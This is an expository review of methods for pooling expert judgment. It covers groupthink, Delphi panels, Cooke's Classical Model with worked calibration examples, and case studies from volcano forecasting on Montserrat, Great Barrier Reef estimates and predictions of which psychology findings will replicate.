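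Janis compared these failures with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis. The missile crisis is an especially useful comparison because it involved many of the same people as the Bay of Pigs. This time Kennedy stayed away from some of the meetings, and his advisers split into smaller groups and criticised each other's plans.

According to Janis, groupthink becomes likely when a cohesive group is cut off from outside advice, has a leader who promotes a favourite option and has no set procedure for examining the alternatives. Stress makes groupthink worse. Members keep their doubts to themselves, press dissenters to conform and take silence for agreement. Some become "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the group.

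Tests of Janis's groupthink theory have given mixed results. In a 1977 experiment, Matie Flowers assigned teams either a leader who encouraged discussion or one who announced a preferred solution at the start. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether the members already knew each other made no difference, although Janis had treated cohesion as central. In 1979, Philip Tetlock compared public statements by the leaders in Janis's cases and found simpler reasoning in the groupthink cases, as the theory predicts. In 1992, he and his colleagues had raters assess historical accounts of such decisions and found that faults in a group's structure and procedure predicted groupthink, but cohesion did not.

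Cohesion can even help. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups of three to identify the culprit in a criminal case. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when each member had different clues. Janis's case studies are also weakened by the fact that he knew how each decision had turned out when he looked for its causes. The advice that leaders hold back their own opinions has better support than the full theory.

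Groupthink is narrower than conformity, since Sherif's subjects conformed but had no group unity to protect. Stasser and Titus's groups could reach the wrong answer even if everyone spoke sincerely. Experts also sometimes agree because they have all looked at good evidence, as we would hope.

Minutes that record only a unanimous conclusion don't show why the experts agreed. Their private answers from before and after the meeting can help explain it. If experts agree in the meeting but still disagree in private afterwards, they were probably conforming. If they changed their minds and can name the fact that persuaded them, the agreement deserves more trust. If they already agreed in private before the meeting, pressure in the meeting didn't cause the agreement, but they may all have relied on the same bad source.

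### Delphi compared with meetings

Delphi panels use anonymous questionnaires, which should avoid much of this pressure, so they ought to give more accurate answers than meetings. Gene Rowe and George Wright counted the available comparisons in a 1999 review. Delphi beat ordinary group discussion in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. It beat a plain average of people's separate answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. It did not consistently beat other structured methods.

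Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, excluded two studies from their comparison of Delphi with discussion because those studies hadn't measured accuracy on numerical questions. In the remaining six, Delphi did better than discussion in three, worse in one and equally well in two. This favours Delphi, but the number of studies is very small.

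Graefe and Armstrong then ran their own experiment with 227 students in 44 groups, with 11 groups for each method. The groups answered ten questions, such as what percentage of Americans were 65 or over in 2000, given that the figure was 4.1% in 1900. People in the nominal groups answered alone, talked, and answered alone again. Participants in the prediction markets traded contracts whose value depended on the correct answer.

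| Method | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 |
| Face-to-face meetings | 7.21 |

The order is what supporters of structured methods would expect, except perhaps for the markets' poor result. Overall, though, the differences were not statistically significant. Delphi was significantly better than meetings on two of the ten questions and never significantly worse. It was also the only method that significantly improved on a simple average of its members' first answers.

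The students generally preferred methods that involved talking, and rated meetings and nominal groups higher for cooperation and satisfaction than Delphi or the markets. But those who had met face to face had the least confidence in their group's answers, while Delphi participants had the most.

Some older results favour meetings. Sackman describes a 1970 study by Farquhar in which people estimated a complex software task. The group that met face to face did substantially better than those using Delphi. Such a task has many connected parts, so people may have gained more from explaining their reasoning to each other than they would have on an almanac question.

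### Sackman's attack on Delphi

Sackman thought much of the evidence for Delphi came from unfair comparisons with meetings. In an often-cited 1966 experiment, Campbell had graduate students forecast 16 economic indicators, and the Delphi groups were more accurate than the groups that met. But the groups that met had no leader and had to spend a fixed time on each indicator, whether or not they had finished. Sackman thought even electing a chair might have changed the result.

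He also doubted that agreement in Delphi meant much, and compared participants who converge on the group's median to Sherif's subjects in the dark room. He timed himself as a panellist in a Delphi study with 207 questions, spent an average of 19 seconds on each, and had no confidence in his answers. He argued that anonymity also left nobody accountable for a bad forecast.

His most damaging claim was that experts often did no better than anyone else. In a 1950 study, the better-informed half of a group got 56% of short-term predictions right, compared with 50% for the other half, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. In another study, 25 housewives and 26 experts gave very similar forecasts about communications services in the home. This second result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the study didn't check the forecasts against what later happened, and both groups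 could have been equally wrong.

Olaf Helmer, one of Delphi's inventors, called the report a "singularly vituperative attack" based almost entirely on misconceptions, though he accepted that many other criticisms of Delphi were justified and that it needed more research. OBrien (1978), in *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning*, recounts that a journal devoted a whole issue to responses to the report. OBrien concluded that the method's validity was still unestablished after 25 years.

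Rowe, Wright and Bolger gave a more useful reply in *Delphi* in 1991. They argued that inconsistent laboratory results should not count heavily against the method, because the versions tested differed too much from each other and from what its inventors intended. This argument weakens Sackman's case, but it equally weakens any claim that laboratory studies have shown that Delphi works. They also thought that typical Delphi studies gave participants inadequate feedback, which fits Sackman's complaint about medians. Participants who see only a number can move towards it but learn little from it.

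### From students to experts

The brainstorming experiments measured how many ideas people produced and, in some cases, how good the ideas were. The comparisons by Campbell, Graefe and Armstrong measured accuracy on questions that somebody else had written. Stasser and Titus had groups choose between three given options, so they measured neither. A result in favour of Delphi on almanac questions is therefore no evidence that Delphi would find more hazards, and producing many ideas alone doesn't show that people would estimate probabilities well.

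Most of the participants were also students, with little at stake. Experts can't all speak at once either, so taking turns probably hinders them too. But an expert who has thought about a subject for years can bring a list to the meeting, so results from 15 minutes of brainstorming may overstate how many ideas a day-long workshop would lose.

Graefe and Armstrong expect face-to-face meetings to do worse among professionals than in their experiment, because their student groups had no hierarchy. They also expect structured methods to help more when participants have different knowledge to exchange, which their almanac questions didn't require. Both predictions are plausible, but they didn't test either.

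An experiment by Nutt, which OBrien describes, comes closer to comparing experts with outsiders on an open-ended task. Groups of experts and groups of consumers drew up health plans using the nominal group technique. The experts' plans were of much higher quality, while the consumers' were more innovative but unacceptable to the experts. A panel of specialists alone might likewise reject an unfamiliar hazard, though the experiment doesn't show how many of the consumers' ideas would have worked.

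## What did volcanology learn from scoring its experts?

In 1976 a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe showed signs of unrest, and the scientists advising the authorities disagreed in public about what it would do. An eruption on nearby Martinique had killed as many as 29,000 people in 1902, and officials wanted to avoid casualties above almost all else. They ordered a major evacuation that lasted several months, but the full eruption never came. *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (Aspinall, 2006) describes the bitter recriminations that followed and the damage to volcanologists' credibility.

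In 1994 Willy Aspinall and Gordon Woo proposed a formal procedure for collecting volcanologists' opinions in a crisis. They recommended the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke and others at Delft University of Technology had developed for the European Space Agency. In this model, experts answer seed questions, whose answers the analysts know or will soon know. Experts who judge their own uncertainty well on these questions get more weight in the panel's forecasts.

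They soon had a chance to try it. In July 1995 the Soufrière Hills volcano began erupting after 400 years of quiet on Montserrat, a British island with about 12,000 inhabitants. Over the following years it destroyed the main town, Plymouth. In June 1997 a pyroclastic flow, a fast avalanche of hot gas and ash, killed 19 people. By 2014 just over 4,000 people lived on the island.

### Forecasting Montserrat

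In the first months, the scientists gave probabilities for an event tree, a diagram that starts from the volcano's current state and branches into what could happen next. Along one path, a lava dome might grow, collapse and send pyroclastic flows towards a particular part of the island. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of the whole sequence.

A risk panel took over this work in December 1997, and a Scientific Advisory Committee replaced it in 2003. *Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) reports that the committee usually met every six months and judged 10 to 30 scenarios, typically for the year ahead. The committee kept the list short because the process was tiring, so it sometimes covered only major hazards such as explosions and large dome collapses. Each forecast was valid only until the next significant event at the volcano.

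In a typical question from *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, 2013), the committee estimated the probability that, given current conditions, the first significant development in the next year would be lava starting to flow again. Its combined answer was 34%, with a range from 6% to 66%.

Analysts fed these probabilities and census data on where people lived into simulations. The simulations estimated the chance of any given number of deaths, and each resident's chance of being killed by the volcano in a year. The authorities particularly liked a chart that compared this individual risk with the risks of everyday hazards and various jobs. The analysts could also show how much safer people would be if officials extended the evacuated area.

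It is harder to tell how much the forecasts changed officials' decisions. The island's volcano observatory gave the day-to-day advice, and officials never formally explained to the committee why they moved a boundary. Aspinall and Wadge say that few if any of these decisions can be traced directly to the committee's advice, though most were consistent with it. Several later flows travelled further towards populated areas and could easily have killed people if officials had not restricted access. When Aspinall and Wadge wrote, the volcano had killed nobody since June 1997, but the observatory's monitoring and the evacuations deserve credit for that along with the elicitation.

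### Turning test answers into weights

Analysts wrote Montserrat's seed questions hurriedly in the first weeks of the crisis. One asked what percentage of deaths pyroclastic flows had caused worldwide, and another asked for the published cost of a well-known evacuation. The questions were meant to test people's reasoning about hazards more than their scholarship. More than 70 scientists and technicians worked on the monitoring in the first decade, and nearly all took the test.

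For each question, an expert gives three values. The expert thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below the first, a 50% chance of falling below the second and a 95% chance of falling below the third. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. These expected shares are p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05), and the shares observed over N seed questions are s.

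The gap between the two is their relative information:

I(s,p) = Σ s ln(s/p)

The sum runs over the four intervals, and an empty interval adds nothing. The result is zero if s equals p and is larger the more they differ.

Even a perfectly calibrated expert will sometimes be unlucky, so the analysts need to know how surprising the gap is. If the expert is calibrated and the questions are independent, 2N·I roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom (three because the four shares add up to one). The calibration score is the probability that a variable with this distribution exceeds the expert's value of 2N·I, which is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through luck. The Classical Model is named for this resemblance to classical hypothesis testing.

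Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers below the 5% value | 0 | 3 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 5 | 2 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 5 | 2 |
| Above the 95% value | 0 | 3 |
| I(s,p) | 0.105 | 0.751 |
| 2N·I | 2.11 | 15.01 |
| Calibration score | 0.55 | 0.002 |

For A, the sum is 2 × 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) = 0.105. For B, it is 2 × 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45), or 1.075 − 0.324 = 0.751. Six of the ten true answers fell outside B's ranges, when only one should have. A calibrated expert would very rarely miss that many by chance.

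A's ranges contained every true answer, but A doesn't get the top score because a calibrated expert's ranges should miss about one answer in ten. The best possible score with ten questions is 0.83, for counts of (1,4,4,1).

Expert A could have scored 0.55 by giving absurdly wide ranges, so the Classical Model also measures informativeness. For each question, the analysts take an interval that covers all the experts' values and, for a seed question, the true answer. They usually extend it by 10% at each end. They then compare each expert's distribution with a flat one over that interval, using the same relative information formula. Suppose the answer is a percentage and the interval runs from 0 to 100. An expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 divides the interval into four ranges and gives them probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. A flat distribution would give them 30%, 20%, 20% and 30%, so the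 expert's information score is 0.55. Answers of 5, 15 and 25 score about 1.2. The analysts average each expert's information scores over the questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their informativeness score, or zero if their calibration score is below a cut-off. If A's average informativeness were 0.55 and B's were 1.2, the products would be about 0.30 and 0.002, so A would get more than 99% of the weight even without a cut-off. Calibration typically affects the weights far more than informativeness does. Aspinall notes that calibration scores in a panel can differ by a factor of more than 10,000, while informativeness seldom differs by more than a factor of three. The analysts then use the weights to average the experts' probability curves.

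The way experts are weighted can change the answer a lot. Aspinall describes a Harvard study for Kuwait's reparations claim after the first Gulf War, in which six experts' best estimates of the number of deaths were 13, 32, 54, 110, 164 and 2,874. Weighting the experts equally gave an estimate of 82 deaths, with a 90% range of 18 to 400, while weighting them by performance gave 35, with a range of 16 to 54. The UN commission hearing the claim rejected this kind of evidence as "not actual data".

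### How much is left to the analyst?

The scores are less precise than they look. Hanea and Nane (2021) show in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that the chi-squared approximation is poor with only ten seed questions. In their example, two experts give identical ranges, but one gets four medians exactly right. Because a true answer equal to the median counts as falling in the interval below it, that expert scores 0.39 while the other scores 0.83. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into such differences and recommend at least 15 seed questions for a typical workshop, instead of the eight to ten Cooke originally suggested.

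The choice of cut-off matters more. The theory behind the scores requires a cut-off so that experts score best in the long run by stating what they really believe, but it doesn't determine where the cut-off should be. Analysts often try every possible cut-off and keep the one that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. This can leave most of the panel with no weight, which the study's funders may not accept. In a British study of dam safety, the funders and analysts agreed that at least six of the 11 experts had to keep some weight.

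Analysts can also narrow the differences between experts' scores by replacing N in the formula with a smaller number, as if they had asked fewer questions. With the Montserrat staff's full scores, the highest weight was 48,000 times the lowest. Cutting N to a third reduced that ratio to 27. Aspinall acknowledges that stakeholders tend to find the more even weights more tolerable.

### Montserrat's record

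Aspinall and Wadge checked 110 of the committee's forecasts against what happened, using the Brier skill score. This compares a forecast's Brier score with that of a reference forecast:

skill = 1 − (forecast's Brier score ÷ reference's Brier score)

A positive skill score means the forecast did better than the reference. Suppose the reference is 50% and the committee says there is a 34% chance that lava will flow again. The skill score is 1 − 0.1156/0.25, or 0.54, if it doesn't, and 1 − 0.4356/0.25, or −0.74, if it does.

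| | Forecasts | Positive skill | Zero or negative skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 110 | 84 (76%) | 26 (24%) |
| Life-critical | 75 | 61 (81%) | 14 (19%) |

(Aspinall's slides give the second success rate as 83%, as do Aspinall and Wadge, but 61 out of 75 is 81%.)

This is good evidence that the committee knew something useful about the volcano, and few expert panels have published anything like it. But the percentages may overstate the committee's skill. Aspinall and Wadge describe the reference only as an "uninformed" baseline. If it was around 50%, forecasters could beat it most of the time just by giving low probabilities to events that seldom happen. The 14 life-critical failures included some important life-threatening scenarios, and the scorecard doesn't show whether the committee's probabilities for those were too high or too low, which matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether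 to evacuate.

The record also doesn't show that scoring the experts helped, because Aspinall and Wadge didn't compare the weighted forecasts with a plain average of the same experts' answers.

### An imaginary eruption on Réunion

In April 2021, 28 experts from nine countries used the Classical Model in a video call about a hypothetical eruption of Piton de la Fournaise, a volcano on the French island of Réunion in the Indian Ocean. *Structured elicitation of expert judgement in real-time eruption scenarios*, by Tadini, Harris and colleagues, describes the exercise. The volcano had erupted 81 times inside its uninhabited caldera since the local observatory opened in 1979, but only twice outside it. In the scenario, lava broke out beside a town of about 6,000 people, a situation almost nobody had experience managing.

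The experts received four bulletins, 20 minutes apart, each with three questions. After the first, they judged how likely an eruption was to begin within six hours. Their combined distribution had a median of 41%, but few of them would have given that answer. The distribution for the university and observatory scientists peaked at about 90%, while the one for a group of four, mostly civil protection officers, peaked at about 20%. This disagreement was still visible in the combined distribution, which had two peaks. In the script, the eruption had begun by the next bulletin, set seven hours later, but the organisers wrote the script, so the outcome doesn't show which group was right.

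The exercise also shows how much depends on the analysts' choices. The cut-off that gave the best score on the seed questions would have left only two of the 28 experts with any weight, so the organisers lowered it to 1%, which let in eight. They also dropped one of the 16 seed questions because its answers were so scattered. Tadini and colleagues give reasons and precedents for both decisions, and neither seems unreasonable. But the organisers made them after seeing the experts' answers, when it is easiest to tune a method towards a result that looks sensible. Choosing the cut-off and the seed questions in advance would remove that worry.

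Tadini and colleagues suggest testing experts once or twice a year while a volcano is quiet, so their weights are ready when a crisis begins. They also recommend preparing the main questions in advance, because writing and refining their own questions took 12 months.

### Do performance weights beat a plain average?

The obvious test is which kind of forecast came closer to the truth on the questions that mattered. Usually nobody learns those answers in time, so researchers have mostly had to use the seed questions both to weight the experts and to test the forecasts.

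Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, analysed 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them. Each combined forecast was scored as if it came from one expert, by multiplying its calibration by its informativeness. This test favours performance weights because the analysts chose them to do well on the same seed questions used in the test.

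To test the weights out of sample, Colson and Cooke set them using 80% of the seed questions and scored the forecasts on the remaining 20%. They repeated this for every possible split, which means 45 splits for a study with ten questions. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) later extended the test to 49 studies.

| Test | Studies | Performance weights better | Average ratio of scores |
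|---|---|---|---|
| Within the sample | 33 | 32 | 3.36 |
| Outside the sample | 33 | 26 | 1.44 |
| Outside the sample | 49 | 42 | 1.63 |

(The averages are geometric means. A ratio above 1 favours performance weights.)

Performance weights lose most, but not all, of their advantage outside the sample. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would do better in at least 26 of 33 studies only about one time in a thousand.

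Performance weights gave narrower, and so more informative, forecasts than equal weights, but the forecasts were slightly less well calibrated. In the 49 studies, the average out-of-sample calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Performance weights still came out ahead because the measure multiplies calibration by informativeness. Cooke and colleagues consider the loss of calibration modest and more than worth it. That seems right for somebody who needs a usable estimate of a cost, but an official deciding where people can safely sleep might reasonably prefer the wider range.

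The same data are strong evidence that some experts are consistently better calibrated than others. Only 133 of the 516 experts had calibration scores above 0.05, so most of them resembled B more than A. To check whether the differences were luck, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, giving each artificial expert a random mix of real experts' answers. If the real experts had been interchangeable, their average calibration would have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Ten questions may still be too few to identify the better experts reliably.

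### Clemen's objection

In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen asked whether performance weights would do well on questions not used to set them. As Colson and Cooke recount, he removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and tested the forecast on the removed question. Performance weights won in nine of 14 studies. If each result were a coin flip, they would win at least that many about one time in five. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng then applied the same test to larger sets of studies. They found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant difference across 40.

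Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Removing a question also removes the evidence in favour of the experts who answered it well, so those experts have less influence over the forecast for that question.

They illustrate this with a coin. One expert says the chance of heads is 80% and the other says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the evidence supports them equally, so they get equal weights and the combined forecast is 50%. If one of the tails is removed, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the combined chance of heads becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. The forecast then gives the removed tail a probability of only 32%. Removing a head causes the same problem in reverse. Over ten tosses, the forecasts' likelihood falls to (0.32/0.50)¹⁰, or about 1% of what it would have been with 50%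 forecasts.

The bias does weaken Clemen's result. But the example is also a small problem for performance weights, since one toss is enough to make one expert count four times as much as the other. Real weights can be even less stable. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, eight experts received weight in at least one split, and seven of them had all the weight in some splits and none in others. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests support the method in general but can't validate the particular weights a study ends up using.

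Cooke devised the method and co-wrote both of these validation papers, which judge forecasts by the same kind of score that sets the weights. Colson and Cooke report some evidence from a different measure. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tested every possible split in an earlier set of studies, and the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth 74% of the time. Colson and Cooke used Eggstaff's program for their own analysis after correcting some errors in it, and they complain that other researchers' programs give inconsistent results. It would be useful for someone with no stake in the method to repeat the whole exercise.

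### What another field would need

These results are about estimation. Getting similar results for frontier AI would first require seed questions that draw on the same skill as the real questions. Cooke and two colleagues found in 1988 that performance on almanac questions didn't predict performance in an expert's own field. Hanea and Nane think the best seed questions ask experts to predict something in the same field, with answers that analysts can check soon afterwards. Their last resort is to ask about past facts in a neighbouring field. They also want seed questions to have the same format as the real ones, because a couple of studies found that people who were good at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

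Seed questions can be more or less relevant to the real task. The analysts working on New Zealand's oyster parasite had no data on that parasite in that oyster, so they asked about related pairs of parasites and oysters. The questions used on Montserrat, about worldwide deaths and the cost of an evacuation, were further from the real task, which was to predict what one volcano would do next. It is even less clear whether anyone can write good seed questions about catastrophic AI risks.

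Montserrat's committee could also learn from repeated events, because it made similar forecasts about the same volcano for years and most could be checked within 12 months. Aspinall and Wadge could not have scored 110 forecasts without that repetition, and there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes.

Finally, someone has to define the scenarios. Volcanologists knew from watching similar volcanoes elsewhere that domes collapse and send out pyroclastic flows. Aspinall and Wadge say that no hazard at Montserrat had yet surprised the scientists or been larger than the scenarios allowed for. That is reassuring, although they were judging their own committee, and the success was due to decades of earlier observation.

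Weighting the experts' answers can't make up for a false premise in the question. Aspinall describes an international panel that estimated how many people carried XMRV, a virus that some researchers had linked to chronic fatigue syndrome. The panel estimated that 1 in 279 Americans had the virus. In Colson and Cooke's data, the panel's weighted forecast has a calibration score of 0.83, one of the best of the 33 studies. Other researchers later concluded that XMRV was a laboratory contaminant and wasn't spreading among people.

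## How well have structured estimates worked in conservation?

Conservation managers often have to act before they have good data on a species. Collecting better data costs money and takes time, and the species may decline further in the meantime. So managers ask experts for estimates, which go into threatened-species listings, impact assessments and plans for protected areas. Officials may use these estimates just as they would use measurements, and in many cases nobody later takes measurements to replace them.

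Hemming and colleagues complain that expert judgment in conservation has often been collected informally. Assessors of the Great Barrier Reef mostly rated its condition as "very good", "good", "poor" or "very poor". The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the Red List of threatened species, let a single expert decide how uncertain an extinction assessment was. When it wanted a group's judgment, it asked for consensus but gave little or no advice on how to reach it.

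Some questions can hardly be answered without experts. The largest global database on how land use affects wildlife numbers has only 35 studies from sub-Saharan Africa that compare an altered site with an intact one. Clements, Do Linh San and colleagues (2024), in *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, used the IDEA protocol to fill this gap. Their 200 experts made 31,313 estimates, such as what fraction of an undisturbed population of cave-roosting bats would remain in a city centre or on small farms. Most of the estimates would be very hard to check because the baseline is wildlife numbers before modern industry, and almost no records of those exist.

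### Thirteen questions about a reef

The Great Barrier Reef is a better place to test the protocol because scientists monitor it regularly. In 2016 Hemming and colleagues invited 305 people to predict what the monitoring would find. 76 people answered the first round, and 58 of them also answered the second. Most were ecologists, but some were fisheries managers or epidemiologists. Half of the 14 questions were about living things, such as the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one reef, and half were about physical conditions, such as the flow of the Burdekin River. The team dropped one question, about stranded turtles, because the reporting methods changed during the study. The monitoring results for the other 13 came in between May and October.

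To score the best guesses, the researchers rescaled each question so that the lowest guess anyone gave was 0 and the highest was 1. If *b* is the rescaled guess and *x* the rescaled truth, the error is:

|log₁₀((*x* + 1)/(*b* + 1))|

They averaged this over the questions. A perfect score is zero and the worst possible is about 0.3. The numbers mean little on their own, because one extreme guess stretches the scale. One participant put the starfish density at 60, when the truth was 0.14. A guess of 4 is nearly 30 times too high, but with 60 at the top of the scale, its error is only about 0.03. The scores are still useful for comparing people who answered the same questions.

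| Error in best guesses | Median individual | Median group |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 0.042 | 0.032 |
| Second round | 0.035 | 0.027 |

A group's answer here is the average of its members' answers. A typical person's first guess had an error of 0.042, compared with 0.027 for a typical group's final average. About two-thirds of that improvement came from averaging the first guesses, before anyone had seen anyone else's. The groups had between five and nine members by the end, and averaging all 58 people's answers did no better than a typical group.

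The groups' ranges were meant to contain the truth 80% of the time, or on 10 or 11 of the 13 questions. The median group's ranges contained it on nine questions in the first round (69%) and ten in the second (77%). The second result is close to the target, though the improvement was only one question. The ranges were about as wide in both rounds, so the groups didn't improve simply by widening them.

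Most people changed few of their answers after the discussion, typically three best guesses and seven ranges. Of the 44 who changed at least one best guess, 36 became more accurate overall and eight less accurate. About two-thirds of a typical person's changes were improvements. The group averages moved in the right direction only 52% of the time, but six of the eight groups still ended up more accurate overall. The largest individual gains on the starfish question mostly came from people realising they had misread it.

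It's unclear whether the discussion caused the improvement, because everyone who answered a second time had seen the charts and comments. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that being asked to think again might have been enough. That is a real possibility, since feedback didn't improve accuracy in RAND's 1964 experiment.

The participants also seem to have relied on the past data that came with some questions, and some described fitting a straight line to it. This works well enough when next year resembles last year, but the researchers were less sure how the estimates would hold up if conditions differed sharply from past data. They now recommend withholding background data until the discussion, so that people start from their own judgment.

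### Reputation and accuracy

Organisers could ask one person instead of a group if they could identify the best forecasters in advance. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested whether this is possible in six workshops with 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, biosecurity and frog ecology. Participants introduced themselves, in some workshops for only about a minute each, and then privately rated how well they and everyone else would do on factual questions in their field. They then answered the questions, discussed them and answered again.

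Participants' ratings of their own expertise closely matched their colleagues' ratings of them, with a correlation of 0.85, and people with more years of experience got higher ratings. But the ratings predicted accuracy poorly. The correlations between a person's rating and their error ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it, and none was statistically significant. A negative correlation means that highly rated people made smaller errors.

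Status may still be slightly informative. The workshops were small, and with 20 people a correlation must reach about ±0.44 to be statistically significant. Most of the correlations were negative, with an average of about −0.18 in both rounds, weighted by workshop size. If that reflects a real effect, status accounts for roughly 3% of the variation in accuracy. An organiser with no other information might reasonably use it as a tie-breaker, but it is a bad reason to let one person's view override everyone else's.

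Burgman and colleagues also found that the group's average usually did at least as well as its most highly regarded member. The comparison is somewhat biased in the group's favor because it uses the group's answers from after discussion and the individual's from before.

The reef study reached much the same conclusion. Age, job title, years of experience and self-rated knowledge were almost useless for predicting who would be accurate, and nobody had recommended the most accurate participants. The one clear difference was between men and women. Women's 80% ranges contained the truth 81% of the time and men's only 61%, although women's ranges were also slightly wider. When participants nominated experts, they named 85 men and 37 women. The researchers compared people on many characteristics, so the difference in accuracy between men and women could be chance, but it suggests that a panel chosen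 by nomination may leave out some good judges.

The results compare people of different standing who all knew something about the subject, so they don't imply that a lay person would have done as well. Burgman and colleagues note that experts generally do better than lay people within their own field, and that experience helps most when feedback is quick and clear, as it is for weather forecasters.

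### Weighting the reef experts

Cooke's performance weights are based on experts' test scores rather than their reputations. Ecologists had hardly used them when Hemming, Hanea and colleagues applied them to the reef answers in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements* (2020). They rescaled each person's range to 90% confidence and weighted the members of each group by their scores on the 13 questions. They compared the results with two methods that weighted everyone equally. One averaged the bounds and best guesses separately, as the original study did, and the other averaged the experts' probability curves.

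| How the answers were combined | 90% ranges containing the truth | Calibration × informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds averaged, equal weights | 77% | 0.14 |
| Curves averaged, equal weights | 85% | 0.41 |
| Curves averaged, best-scoring performance weights | 85% | 0.50 to 0.60 |

(All figures are for the median group. The last row covers two versions of the weights.)

Performance weights helped modestly. They gave ranges that were narrower than those from the equally weighted curves, by about a tenth of the full span of everyone's answers, and that contained the truth just as often. But for an official who mainly wants to avoid surprises, whether to average bounds or curves mattered more than which weights to use. The best-scoring weights, which are not designed to improve best guesses, also made some groups' best guesses less accurate than the median individual's.

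Hemming and colleagues used the same 13 questions to set the weights and to test them, and they warn that improvement elsewhere is not guaranteed. The gain would probably shrink on different questions, as it did in Colson and Cooke's studies.

The weights also took a lot of extra work. Even on a heavily monitored reef, the researchers struggled to write questions about future events whose outcomes would be known within three to six months. Questions about existing data avoid the wait, but experts who answer by email can look up the answers. The software was slow to use and made the analysis hard to reproduce. The Classical Model also assumes continuous quantities, so the analysts had to replace counts of zero, which are common in ecology, with tiny positive numbers.

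Hemming and colleagues think the effort can be worthwhile when much depends on the answer. Their example is the Great Lakes, where the fisheries are very valuable and mismanagement could lead to lawsuits. For smaller decisions, they consider an equal-weight average much safer than relying on one well-credentialed expert.

### Predicting which studies will replicate

Several of the same researchers have also used IDEA outside conservation, to predict whether repeating a published study would give the same result. Many findings in psychology have failed this test, known as replication. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) asked 25 people, mostly young psychology researchers, to judge 25 published claims over two days. In five groups of five, they estimated the probability that a replication would find a statistically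 significant effect in the same direction as the original, discussed each claim face to face, and then estimated again.

The participants' average estimate was on the right side of 50% for 21 of the 25 claims (84%). Their Brier scores improved by 0.03 on average after the discussion, and 20 of the 25 participants became more accurate. Of the 625 individual estimates, 254 moved closer to the outcome, 121 moved further away and 250 stayed the same. One participant cut an estimate from 75% to 40% after learning in the discussion that the original study had involved several tests on an existing data set.

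Earlier surveys of researchers had classified 58% to 86% of claims correctly, and prediction markets 61% to 86%. IDEA's 84% is near the top of both ranges, but this is weak evidence that IDEA is more accurate. With only 25 claims, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 94%, which covers most of the earlier results. Wintle and colleagues also chose only claims whose replications had large enough samples to give a fairly clear answer, which probably made the outcomes easier to predict.

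The replication results were also already public. The researchers left out ten claims that had attracted media attention and asked participants to stay out of the discussion of any claim whose outcome they knew, but a few participants' comments suggested that they recognised a claim.

Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, report the same experiment, so their 84% is not a second success. Given one claim that replicated and one that didn't, the combined forecast would assign the higher probability to the one that replicated about 94% of the time. They compared IDEA with surveys and markets only through published figures, because testing the other methods on the same participants would have doubled their work. The team used the protocol to assess 3,000 claims in 18 months, so it is at least practical on a large scale.

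In Wintle and colleagues' study, education and publications again didn't predict accuracy, but scores on a short statistics quiz did to some extent. The study was small and this part of the analysis was exploratory, but the result fits the idea behind seed questions.

Good results in psychology may not carry over to other fields. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017) used individual forecasts rather than IDEA. The forecasters' average Brier score was 0.61 on studies in their own specialty and 0.52 on other studies, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. They were more optimistic about studies in their own specialty, and none of the five studies replicated. Five is a very small sample, and the same optimism would have scored well if all five had replicated, but the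 result is a reason for caution about asking people to judge the prospects of their own field.

### No open meeting to compare with

The reef, workshop and replication studies compared people's second answers with their first, and the reef and workshop studies also compared groups with individuals. None compared IDEA with an open meeting in which similar experts talk freely and agree on an answer, so they give no direct evidence that IDEA is more accurate than the informal methods it is meant to replace.

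Burgman and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of discussion. In two of their workshops, half the participants saw other people's estimates but didn't discuss them before answering again. Excluding these participants made no important difference to the overall results, but this was not a direct comparison of the two halves.

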